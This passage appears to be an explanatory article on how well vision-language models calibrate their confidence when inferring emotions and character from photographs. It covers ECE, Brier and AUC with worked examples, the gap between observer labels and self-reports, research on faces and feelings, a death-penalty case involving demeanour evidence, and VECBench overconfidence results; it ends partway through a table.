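# How well calibrated vision-language models are when they infer mental states and character from photographs of people

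## What a calibrated claim about a person in a photo would be

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It joins an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to a large language model, which writes the answer. In *EmoCaliber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit this pairing with letting one model take on many visual tasks, because it follows instructions in ordinary language. People can therefore give it a photograph and ask about the character of the person in it, or ask for a mental state attribution, which is a claim about what the person feels, attends to, believes or intends. How far a user should trust such a claim depends on the model's calibration, the match between the confidence it states and the share of its answers that are correct. Calibration has an exact mathematical definition, but the definition assumes that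 somebody knows which answers are correct, and this is often hard to establish from a single photograph of a stranger.

A photo shows a man in a meeting with his brows lowered and his eyes on a laptop. A model might claim that he is scowling, that he is looking at the screen, that he is angry, and that he is a hostile person.

The scowl is a display, meaning something visible on the face or body, so anyone with the photo can check it. Checking the claim about the screen requires working out where the man's gaze lands from the angle of his head and eyes. The photo may be enough for that, but it won't show whether he is reading. Anger is a felt state, something he experienced at that moment, and the photo doesn't record it. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) point out in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* that a frown during a task may mean concentration. Hostility is even harder to infer because it is a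 trait. Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2018), in *First Impressions*, describe traits as habitual patterns of behaviour, thought and emotion that stay fairly stable over time. In the Big Five model of personality, which they review, hostility belongs to the low end of agreeableness. Inferring hostility from this photo would mean treating one moment in one meeting as representative of years of behaviour.

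### What a label records

Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with a dataset's "ground truth", the labels they treat as correct. These labels can record different kinds of things, sometimes under the same emotion word.

Some datasets record the display. For *RAF-AU Database*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) had two experienced coders mark the muscle movements visible in 4,601 faces from the internet. The coders used the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of facial movements in which "action unit 4" is a lowered brow. *Using computer-vision and machine learning to automate facial coding* calls this approach sign-based, as against message-based coding, where a coder names the meaning of the whole expression. The two coders' agreement was only 0.64 (twice the number of movements on which both agreed, divided by the total that the two of them marked). They usually disagreed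 about whether a feature, such as a lowered brow, was a movement or simply how the person looks. Without a neutral photo of the man in the meeting for comparison, even "he is scowling" is therefore somewhat uncertain.

Dataset builders sometimes convert such movements into emotion words by rule. Yan and colleagues report in their review that EmotioNet labels a lowered brow together with lowered lip corners as "sadness". A model that reproduces this label has recognised a facial display, even though the word names a feeling. The review also describes two databases that assign labels differently. In Cohn-Kanade, the label is the expression that the experimenters requested. In BP4D-Spontaneous, it comes from the situation, so someone who smells an unpleasant odour is labelled as disgusted.

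Nobody can ask the person in an internet photo what he felt, so researchers often ask observers. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset in which crowd workers saw a person in a scene and chose from 26 categories to describe what they thought the person was feeling. The categories include both anger and engagement, so the man with the laptop could plausibly receive either or both. One annotator labeled each training image, and usually three labeled each test image. A correct answer is therefore one that agrees with those few strangers, who may disagree with one another.

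Another kind of label records evoked emotion, which is what viewers feel when they look at an image, whether or not it shows anybody. For *EmoSet*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked ten annotators per image questions such as "Do you feel excitement when you see this picture?" and kept an image only when more than seven answered yes. Kosti and colleagues show how evoked emotion can differ from the emotion of the person pictured, using a photo of an athlete who has just lost. The athlete looks sad, but a fan of the winning side may feel happy looking at the picture. VECBench, which Wu and colleagues assembled to test confidence in emotion labels, draws on EmoSet and five other collections, including one of 229 abstract compositions of colour and texture. A good score on VECBench is therefore largely evidence about how well a model predicts viewers' reactions.

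The usual evidence for what someone felt is self-report. In *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020), participants watched recordings of themselves in conversation and rated what they had felt, under explicit instructions to ignore what showed on their faces. One weakness of this method is that people who watch themselves on video are partly observers, so their ratings may reflect how they looked as well as what they felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared two collections of recorded speech. In the first, speakers watched their recordings and then rated how positive or negative they had felt. Their ratings agreed fairly well with observers' ratings (0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In the second, speakers rated themselves right after speaking, and agreement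 was 0.30. The first collection was also acted, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

The same distinction applies to character. An apparent trait is one that observers ascribe to someone from appearance. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) contrasts it with real personality, which researchers measure by self-report questionnaire, and warns that observers' biases enter the labels. Jacques Junior and colleagues write behaviour as a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), and apparent personality as a function of the person, the situation and the observer, A = f(P, S, O). The "correct" answer may therefore change with the observer even when the person being judged stays the same. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) observes that in First Impressions, the largest dataset of this kind, personality is in effect a property of a video clip rather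 than of a person.

So the answer "angry" could count as right on EMOTIC even if the man himself said he wasn't angry. On EmoSet, it would be right if the annotators felt angry when they saw him.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Suppose that somebody has fixed the labels. A model is perfectly calibrated, in the notation of Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, slightly adapted, if

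P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence c, a share c is correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. The definition is the same whether the model writes out a confidence number with its answer (verbalized confidence) or researchers compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

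No finite test can verify the condition exactly, so researchers estimate how far a model departs from it. The most common estimate is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and compares, within each bin B, the share of correct answers, acc(B), with the mean confidence, conf(B):

ECE = Σ (size of B / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|, summed over the M bins.

A score of zero means perfect calibration. Wu and colleagues use ten bins, each 0.1 wide. The choice of bins affects the result, because overconfident and underconfident answers that fall into the same bin can cancel out.

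The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer it takes the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared difference:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − y)², summed over the n answers.

Lower is better. A wrong answer at full confidence costs 1, the maximum.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. Because AUC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, halving every confidence a model stated would leave its AUC unchanged but could make its calibration much worse.

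To illustrate the measures, suppose a model labels the emotion in twenty photos. It gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and six in each group are correct.

The first group has a gap of |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 and the second has a gap of |0.6 − 0.6| = 0. Each group has half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

For the Brier score, each correct answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the first group totals 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30. At 60%, a correct answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36, so the second group totals 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40. The sum is 5.70, and dividing by the twenty answers gives 0.285.

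To compute the AUC, pair each of the 12 correct answers with each of the 8 wrong ones, which gives 96 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs, the wrong answer does in 24, and 48 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (24 + 24) / 96 = 0.5. The model's 90% answers are correct no more often than its 60% answers, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

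Twenty answers are far too few to test calibration properly. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, derives a bound for a simpler quantity, the average of confidence minus outcome. If that average is 0.2 over a whole population of predictions, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 will show an error below 0.05. For samples of 500, the limit falls to 0.4%. This reasoning applies to new cases only if they resemble a draw from the same population, so a good result on posed portraits is weak evidence about candid photos of meetings.

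### Calibrated and still uninformative

A model can be perfectly calibrated without its output being informative about the photo at hand. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) illustrates this with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One predicts a 50% chance of rain every day, while the other predicts either 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second forecaster's predictions help someone decide whether to go out.

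The same trick works on the twenty photos. The model got 12 of 20 right, so its base rate of success is 60%. Suppose that it kept the same answers and attached "60%" to every one of them. Its ECE would drop from 0.15 to zero. Compare a third model, also right 12 times out of 20, that gives ten answers at 90% confidence with nine correct and ten at 30% with three correct:

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
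|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% confidence, six of ten correct in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% confidence throughout, twelve of twenty correct | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% confidence with nine of ten correct, 30% with three of ten | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The second and third models have the same ECE but differ on the other two measures. Höltgen explains that the Brier score splits into a term for calibration and a term for sharpness, or refinement, which is how much information the predictions carry. In the first row, the calibration term is half of 0.3², or 0.045, and the remaining 0.24 reflects the failure to separate good answers from bad. Stating the base rate removes the 0.045 but not the 0.24, which only the third model reduces.

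A forecaster who always states the base rate is little help in making decisions. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 3, so it is better to carry one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. If the forecast is always the base rate, the advice is the same every day. Likewise, if a vision-language model attaches "60%" to every reading of every face, its confidence can't help a user decide which readings to act on. An ECE reported without a Brier score or an AUC is therefore little evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

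### Calibrated to observers, wrong about the person

A model can also be calibrated to what observers think and be wrong about the person. Suppose a model labels 100 photos of men with lowered brows "angry", each time with 80% confidence, and annotators chose "angry" for 80 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated against the annotators' labels. But if only 30 of the men reported being angry and the rest had been concentrating, the same answers are overconfident by 50 percentage points against the men's own reports. These numbers are invented, but the formulas allow them because y records only whether an answer matches the label the researchers chose. For feelings, that choice can change whether a model counts as well calibrated. Höltgen notes that rain involves a choice of this kind too, since somebody has to decide how much water counts as rain.

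Evidence from video, speech and text suggests that a model's agreement with observers can differ from its agreement with people's own reports of what they feel. Hong and colleagues had a vision-language model describe people's emotions in short videos of work with a robot, and measured how similar in meaning the descriptions were to human ones. Similarity was 0.860 against observers' descriptions and, in a second study, 0.693 against the participants' own reports. The researchers acknowledge that the studies' different tasks could explain some of the drop, but think it more likely that the model has access only to what an observer can see, not to the inner state. Crude descriptions also score high on this measure. The output of an older face-and-object classifier, which for one clip was just "neutral person", averaged 0.771 against observers' descriptions. The figures are therefore better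 evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

El-Tawil and colleagues avoid the problem of different tasks by testing the same models against both observers' and speakers' labels. They trained speech and text models on observers' ratings and tested them on recorded monologues. The speech model's agreement on how calm or excited the speaker was came to 0.48 with observers and 0.03 with the speakers themselves. The text models' agreement on how positive or negative the speaker felt fell from above 0.6 with observers to about 0.3 with speakers. The gap was much smaller when the monologue was about something personally significant to the speaker, where one language model reached 0.8. But the researchers estimated that significance from the speaker's words, which a photo doesn't contain. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) likewise reports low agreement between people's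 own emotion labels and those of outside annotators in written customer-service exchanges. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Some researchers would accept the observer's standard alone. *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (2019), which presents a video dataset with both kinds of rating, argues that machines should aim to infer perceived emotion because they have only outward cues to work with. That is a reasonable aim, but it limits what a system's confidence can refer to. A model that has learned to match observers can justify "most people would say he looks angry, 80%". If it writes "he is angry, 80%", it presents its confidence about how he looks to observers as confidence about what he feels, and the reader has no way to tell.

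## What facial expressions reveal about feeling

If a vision-language model outputs "he is angry, 80%" as an estimate of what a man feels, that confidence is justified only if the photo carries enough information about his feelings. A better model might extract more of this information, but it would still be limited to what the photo contains. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how closely facial movements track feelings. They mostly studied people in laboratories rather than photos from the internet, but their results still limit how confident any observer, human or machine, can justifiably be when inferring feelings from a face.

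In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed this research for people outside the field who rely on it. They tested what they call the common view, that certain emotions each have a configuration of facial movements distinctive enough to diagnose the emotion. The review concentrates on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise because they dominate the literature. It covers how people move their faces during emotional episodes and what perceivers infer from faces, and includes studies of cities, small remote societies, infants and people born blind. Lisa Feldman Barrett is a prominent critic of the common view. Two of her co-authors, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had earlier published experiments that relied on it, and the review describes those experiments as flawed.

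### Four conditions for reading an emotion from a face

Someone who sees a scowl and concludes that a person is angry makes a reverse inference, from a visible effect to a hidden cause. Barrett and colleagues express this as the conditional probability that a person is angry given that he is scowling, P(anger | scowl). They set four conditions for trusting such an inference.

- **Reliability:** angry people scowl often, so P(scowl | anger) is high.
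- **Specificity:** people who aren't angry rarely scowl. Scowls of confusion or indigestion count against it.
- **Generalizability:** both patterns hold across studies, situations and populations.
- **Validity:** evidence other than the face shows that the scowling person really is angry.

For reliability and specificity, the review counts rates of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. It takes these cutoffs from earlier work, including papers by Paul Ekman and Dacher Keltner, who defend the idea that emotions have characteristic expressions.

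### How often the predicted expression appears

In a typical experiment, researchers expose participants to a film clip, picture or event meant to evoke an emotion, ask them what they feel, and record their facial movements. A 2017 meta-analysis by Durán, Reisenzein and Fernández-Dols combined the results of 37 articles on such experiments. Barrett and colleagues report that participants made the predicted expression more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear, but that the link between emotion and expression was weak.

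Durán and Fernández-Dols then expanded the analysis to 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The correlation between the intensity of the predicted facial configuration and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in one measure therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in the other (0.31² ≈ 0.10). For individual emotions, the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.45.

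The analysis also found that the predicted face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, with a range from 11% to 35% across emotions. An observer relying on the textbook expression would have missed the emotion in nearly four out of five episodes. For anger, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary of a newer article by Barrett and colleagues, gives a rate of 35% in Western studies, which equals the top of the range in the 2019 review. In the other 65% of cases, people did something else, such as banging a fist on the table.

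Film clips shown in a laboratory may evoke only mild anger, which may never show on the face. Weak correlations between anger and facial expression in such studies therefore don't rule out a stronger link when people are angrier. But much of the anger in an office or at a family dinner is presumably mild too, so it may not show in ordinary photographs either.

There is less evidence on specificity because most of the studies don't report how often the predicted face appeared when the emotion was absent. Neither version of the meta-analysis could therefore give an overall figure. Barrett and colleagues instead cite individual cases where specificity fails, such as the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Experiments show that people can produce this smile on purpose when they aren't happy, although many people regard it as a spontaneous sign of real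 happiness.

### No independent test of anger

All of these figures depend on how researchers decided that a participant was angry. Ideally they would use a measurement that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment, such as heart rate, sweating or brain activity. Barrett and colleagues find no such measurement that reliably identifies any one emotion. The skin's electrical conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and it also rises during other emotions.

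Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, are more sympathetic to the idea of distinct bodily responses, but they also report that nobody has found a specific pattern for a category as broad as anger. They cite evidence of patterns for narrower kinds, such as anger in self-defence. If those findings hold up, "angry" may be too broad a label to match a single bodily pattern.

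Most researchers therefore rely on self-reports, although some people have trouble putting emotions into words and others may not notice what they are feeling. Random errors in these reports lower the measured correlation, so the true correlation between faces and feelings could be somewhat higher than 0.31. Barrett and colleagues argue that every known association between faces and emotions is an agreement between human judgments, whether those of participants, observers or scientists, so studies that report accuracy are measuring this agreement.

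### From a scowl to a probability

The experiments estimate P(scowl | angry). Somebody looking at a photo of a scowling man needs P(angry | scowl), and the two can be far apart. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl)

The denominator counts everyone who scowls, angry or not:

P(scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) + P(scowl | not angry) × P(not angry)

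We can use the 35% from the Western studies as the probability that an angry person scowls. No good estimates exist for the other two inputs, so for illustration we can assume that 10% of the people in a set of photos are angry and that 10% of the rest scowl anyway.

Out of 1,000 people, 100 are then angry, and 35 of those scowl. Of the 900 who aren't angry, 90 scowl. That makes 125 scowling people, so P(angry | scowl) = 35 / 125 = 28%. Seeing a scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 28%, but a scowling person in these photos is still more likely not to be angry.

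The answer depends heavily on the assumed share of angry people and the assumed rate of scowling among everyone else. In the table, both vary while P(scowl | angry) stays at 35%.

| Share of people who are angry | 5% of others scowl | 10% of others scowl | 20% of others scowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 44% | 28% | 16% |
| 30% | 75% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 88% | 78% | 64% |

With the middle column's numbers, a scowl would justify "angry, 80%" only if about 53% of all the people, scowling or not, were angry. The absence of a scowl is even less informative. If 10% of people are angry, it lowers the probability of anger only to about 7%.

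Even if angry people scowled with what the review calls strong reliability, a scowl could still be weak evidence that a particular person was angry. Suppose that one person in ten is angry. If 90% of angry people and 10% of others scowled, half of the people scowling would be angry. If the rates were 70% and 30%, which is the lower edge of "strong", only 21% of them would be.

The calculation also means that a model calibrated on a test set can be overconfident on other photos. Suppose that half of the people in a test set are angry and that people scowl at the rates in the middle column. A model that answers "angry, 78%" for every scowl is perfectly calibrated on those answers. On office photos in which one person in ten is angry and the scowling rates are the same, those answers are correct 28% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the share of angry people, which a single photo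 doesn't show.

The arithmetic so far assumes that the observer identifies every scowl correctly. Errors at that step weaken the evidence further. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2017 contest in which older computer-vision algorithms, not vision-language models, detected facial movements in everyday images. Measured against expert coders, their accuracy was below 83%, compared with about 90% or more for posed, well-lit faces seen from the front.

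### What the rest of the picture adds

People seldom judge a face by itself, and a photo usually shows more than a face. In the calculation, context can change both the share of people likely to be angry and how often people who aren't angry scowl. In a meeting where everyone is reading a dense spreadsheet, perhaps 20% of the people who aren't angry have lowered brows. The table then gives a 16% chance that the man with the laptop is angry. If the photo instead showed him standing and shouting at a colleague, a sensible starting estimate of the chance that he is angry would be much higher.

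In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams to show that viewers interpret the same facial movements differently once they know the context. When the photo is cropped tightly to her face, it is easy to misread. The full picture shows her in triumph after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Barrett chose the photo because it misleads, so it is evidence that context can reverse a reading, but not of how often this happens.

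Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a study in which three experts coded the facial movements in 604 photographs of professional actors portraying written scenarios. Barrett argues in the article that if scowls had evolved to signal anger, famous actors should scowl when they portray anger and at no other time. The researchers concluded that one facial configuration can express different emotions depending on the context. Acting is weak evidence about what people feel, because actors choose what to show. It is better evidence about how people communicate emotion, and even professional actors didn't rely on a fixed match between expressions and emotions.

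A still photo shows only part of the relevant context. Barrett and colleagues list factors that may affect how a person expresses anger, including the place, who else is present, what happened a moment earlier, how much the person slept and how hungry they are. A photo of a meeting may show the place and the other people there, but it can't show what someone said just before or how much the person slept.

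### Basic emotions and constructed emotions

Researchers disagree about why the link between faces and feelings is loose. Irish (2025), in *The Universality of Emotion*, traces one position from Charles Darwin, who held that the main human expressions are the same throughout the world, through the psychologist Silvan Tomkins to Ekman. According to Ekman's basic emotion theory, humans evolved a small number of distinct emotions, such as fear and anger, each of which is a response to a recurring challenge and triggers a typical pattern of facial movements.

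The main support for this theory is that people in many cultures match faces to emotion words far more often than chance. Irish also cites a survey in which 88% of emotion researchers agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion". Even people who reject universal facial expressions could agree with that statement, and Irish notes that it hides fierce disagreements.

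Van Heijst and colleagues point out that the cross-cultural evidence comes mostly from posed or acted expressions. Such studies can show that people share an idea of what an angry face looks like, but they show much less about how often angry people make that face. Even the shared idea may be less universal than it seems. In experiments that van Heijst and colleagues describe, Americans sorted photos of faces into piles that fitted the standard Western categories better than the piles made by people from remote traditional societies.

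According to the rival theory of constructed emotion, which Barrett developed from 2006 onward, the brain constructs each instance of emotion from past experience, the state of the body and the situation. On this view, anger is a category of varied episodes with no fixed facial expression. An angry person might scowl in one episode, smile in another and sit still in a third, depending on what would help at the time.

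Both theories can accommodate a 35% scowling rate. Basic emotion theorists expect real expressions of each emotion to vary around a prototype, or typical face. They attribute larger departures to separate processes, such as cultural rules about what to show or deliberate suppression. Constructionists consider the variation part of the emotion itself. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a forum post on the dispute, points out that a correlation between zero and one refutes only the extreme critics of Ekman, who would expect zero, and of Barrett, who would expect one. The observed correlations fall in this range.

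Some researchers who study universal expressions have moved away from the six categories. Cowen and Keltner (2021), in *Semantic Space Theory*, describe a decade of work on a wider range of emotional experiences and expressions. They use data to determine how many distinct expressions there are and whether these blend into one another. On this approach, the link between scowls and "anger" might be weak partly because frustration, contempt and determination are all labelled "anger".

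Their best-known evidence on faces comes from a study that applied machine learning to more than six million internet videos and found that particular expressions tend to occur in similar contexts around the world. The study covers far more everyday behaviour than a laboratory could, but it links expressions to situations, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. An article in Scientific American also criticises the labels, because the raters who trained the system had to describe facial movements using a fixed set of emotion words, so the data already treated those movements as signs of emotion.

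Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile basic emotion theory with the theory of constructed emotion. They sorted the research by four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about any trait: how it works, how it develops, what it is good for and how it evolved. They found that both sides largely agree that emotions serve to produce the best response to a situation. On the other questions, they concluded that basic emotion theory explains emotion, meaning an evolved bodily response, while the theory of constructed emotion explains feeling, meaning the conscious experience.

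Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected the proposed reconciliation. They argue that dividing emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory, and that the two approaches can't be reconciled because they start from incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

This disagreement affects how to judge whether a model is right. If van Heijst and colleagues are correct, a man could be in a state of anger without feeling angry, so his honest denial wouldn't settle whether a model was wrong to label him angry. On Barrett and colleagues' view, there is no separate bodily anger for the label to match.

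The two sides disagree less about single still images than their dispute over theory suggests. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict and that faces carry socially important information. They also quote Keltner and a co-author, from the other side, as writing that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a commentary on the 2019 review in which researchers who consider expressions meaningful propose measuring body movements, head movements and the voice along with the face. A photo has no sound and shows movement only as a still pose, so it lacks much of what even these more optimistic researchers want to measure.

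Neither basic emotion theory nor constructionism supports a high-confidence claim about a stranger's feelings from facial movements alone. They differ more over what better data would achieve. A basic emotion theorist can hope that enough information about the culture and the situation would reveal the prototype behind a controlled expression, while a constructionist expects the relation between face and feeling to keep changing with the person and the moment.

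### Why machine learning hasn't settled the dispute

Some scientists hoped that algorithms trained on large amounts of data would show which theory is right. Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both camps in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, summarised by InternetUA. They concluded that the models had merely reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers built into them.

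A hypothetical team believes in six basic emotions, so it collects posed photos of six expressions and has annotators choose among six words. A classifier trained on these labels sorts new posed photos with 95% accuracy. Because the design allowed only six categories, this result is not evidence that there are six distinct expressions, though the team might take it that way. A team of constructionists could collect varied photos, let people describe them freely, and find variation everywhere, with equally little risk of being proved wrong.

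Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, showed the effect in real data, though from brains rather than faces. An earlier study had reported links between patterns of brain activity and ratings of 34 emotion categories. The researchers reanalysed its data with fewer assumptions about how the patterns should group together. They didn't find the original links, but they did find large differences between individuals. Barrett is a co-author, and her theory had predicted this variation, so the reanalysis also started from a point of view. The researchers allow for this by recommending that a hypothesis hold up under several methods of analysis before anyone takes it seriously.

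According to InternetUA, the 2026 article similarly proposes that emotion recognition researchers test the same varied data under different theories and include voice, words and context. Barrett and her colleagues are judging a dispute in which she has taken a side, but the design of this test wouldn't favour her side.

The argument applies to stated confidence as well as to labels. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005 emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100%, so the categories left no room for calm, boredom or a sitter who felt nothing in particular. A vision-language model can describe a face in any words, but its confidence is restricted in the same way when a test gives it seven emotions to choose from.

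### Demeanour as evidence of guilt

Barrett and colleagues note that judges and jurors routinely use facial movements to assess a defendant's guilt and remorse, and that people can lose their children, their freedom or their lives when an inference is wrong.

Melissa Lucio was sentenced to death in 2008 for the murder of her two-year-old daughter, Mariah. At her trial, a Texas Ranger, an officer of the state police, testified that her lowered head and averted eyes indicated guilt, InternetUA reports. He treated a visible posture as proof of a fact that posture can't show, as a model does when it is asked what a person in a photo is hiding.

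A lowered head is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty people lower their heads more often than innocent people in the same situation. An innocent mother whose child has died might lower her head from grief or exhaustion. Barrett and colleagues' review reproduces a list of expressions proposed in basic emotion research, and even that list gives "head down, eyes down" as the expression of shame. A parent can feel ashamed of failing to protect a child without having committed a crime.

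According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face helped stop Lucio's execution in 2022. It is hard to say how much it contributed. According to ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026), the effort to overturn the conviction focused on how Mariah died. Lucio's lawyers argue that the girl fell down a steep staircase two days before her death, while prosecutors say she was abused and point to bruises all over her body.

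The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted Melissa Lucio's execution two days before it was scheduled and ordered a review. In 2024 the original trial judge found Lucio "actually innocent" and concluded that prosecutors had presented false testimony and suppressed evidence. The appeals court rejected that finding five to four on September 24, 2026. It held that Lucio hadn't shown that prosecutors withheld evidence that could have changed the outcome (Ardary, 2026, *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio's bid for new trial*). Lucio remains on death row, and her lawyers have said they will appeal to the federal courts.

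## How confident models are in emotion labels

Facial movements alone rarely justify high confidence about what a stranger feels, so a well-calibrated vision-language model should seldom be highly confident when it has nothing else to go on. Most of the general-purpose models researchers have tested are overconfident even by the easier standard of matching the label other people chose. The size of the calibration error depends on the model, how many emotions it chooses among, and how researchers measure its confidence.

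### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to name the emotion and give a confidence between 0 and 100. The model writes this verbalized confidence as text, so the method works on any model, including commercial ones that return only text. It is the only method that Wu and colleagues report for GPT-5 in their tests on VECBench.

The other methods use probabilities inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can take the probability of the token that decides the answer as the model's confidence. If the model gives "angry" 55% and "focused" 30%, its confidence in "angry" is 55%. This works less well when the model reasons before it answers. Once it has written that the man's brow suggests anger, the word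 "angry" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Researchers can also average the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. Most of these tokens are predictable wording, so the average can be high even when the word for the emotion has a low probability. For example, if 99 tokens in a 100-token reply have a mean probability of 0.90 and the remaining token, the word for the emotion, has a probability of 0.40, the average is (99 × 0.90 + 0.40) / 100, or 0.895.

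These methods can give very different results for the same model. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) compared two of them on six open language models that judged emotions from text alone. The models' average probability for the answer token ranged from 92% to 99.8%, while their accuracy ranged from 71% to 84%. When the models rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, several were underconfident.

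A model's internal confidence can also be more useful than the confidence it writes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with two billion parameters, wrote nearly the same confidence after every answer. On clean images, the AUC was 0.49 for the written confidence, which is chance level, and 0.92 for the internal confidence. The ECE was low for both because the model was almost always accurate and confident.

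### Verbalized confidence on other visual tasks

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, measured verbalized confidence across many vision-language models. The tests covered academic problems with images, educational videos, factual questions about pictures, and mathematics. None involved emotions, but the results show how models behave when the correct answer isn't in dispute.

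Most ordinary chat models and most models that reason in text had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 25 percentage points. On a set of visual mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 43.0% right with an ECE of 53.5 points. OpenAI's o3, which can use images as steps in its reasoning, got 56.0% right with an ECE of 11.1 points. The researchers take this as a sign that visual reasoning improves calibration. The evidence is thin, because only two of their models reason this way, both are closed, and the other, o4-mini, had an ECE of 32.7 points on the same problems.

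Their comparison of pictures with text bears more directly on photographs. They gave the models the same problem in both forms, such as a mathematical function drawn as a graph or written as an equation. The ECE of the largest Qwen2.5-VL model was 20.0 points with text and 43.1 with pictures. Models often did worse when they had to get the information from an image, but their confidence didn't fall accordingly.

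As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues propose a two-step prompt. The model first describes the picture and gives its confidence in the description. It then answers the question and gives a second confidence that takes the first into account. For the photo of the man with the laptop, it would first output something like "lowered brows, eyes on the screen, 90%" and then estimate how likely anger is.

On the picture problems, this lowered the ECE of the largest Qwen2.5-VL model from 43.1 to 36.5 points, which is still very poor, while accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. When a model is this overconfident, higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same, so about half of the improvement could come from accuracy alone. For emotions, the prompt could help a model detect that a face is blurred or half hidden, but a confident and correct description of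 a scowl does not establish what the scowl means.

### Fine and coarse labels on VECBench

Four VECBench tests, each with 1,000 images, require a model to choose among seven, eight or 25 emotions. Two others require only a choice between positive and negative. Wu and colleagues call all six tests in-domain because the tests use datasets that also supplied training images for the team's own model, EmoCaliber.

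On the detailed labels, GPT-5 was right 43.15% of the time, with an ECE of 28.20 points. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so GPT-5's mean confidence was at most 43.15 + 28.20, or about 71%. It was that high if the model was overconfident in every bin, and lower if some bins were underconfident. The following table gives the same sum for two open models and for the positive/negative tests.

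| Model | Detailed labels: accuracy | ECE (points) | Highest possible mean confidence | Positive/negative: accuracy | ECE (points) | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 40.73% | 49.20 | 89.9% | 77.20% | 13.81 | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44.98% | 48.95 | 93.9% | 81.50% | 12.13 | 93.6% |
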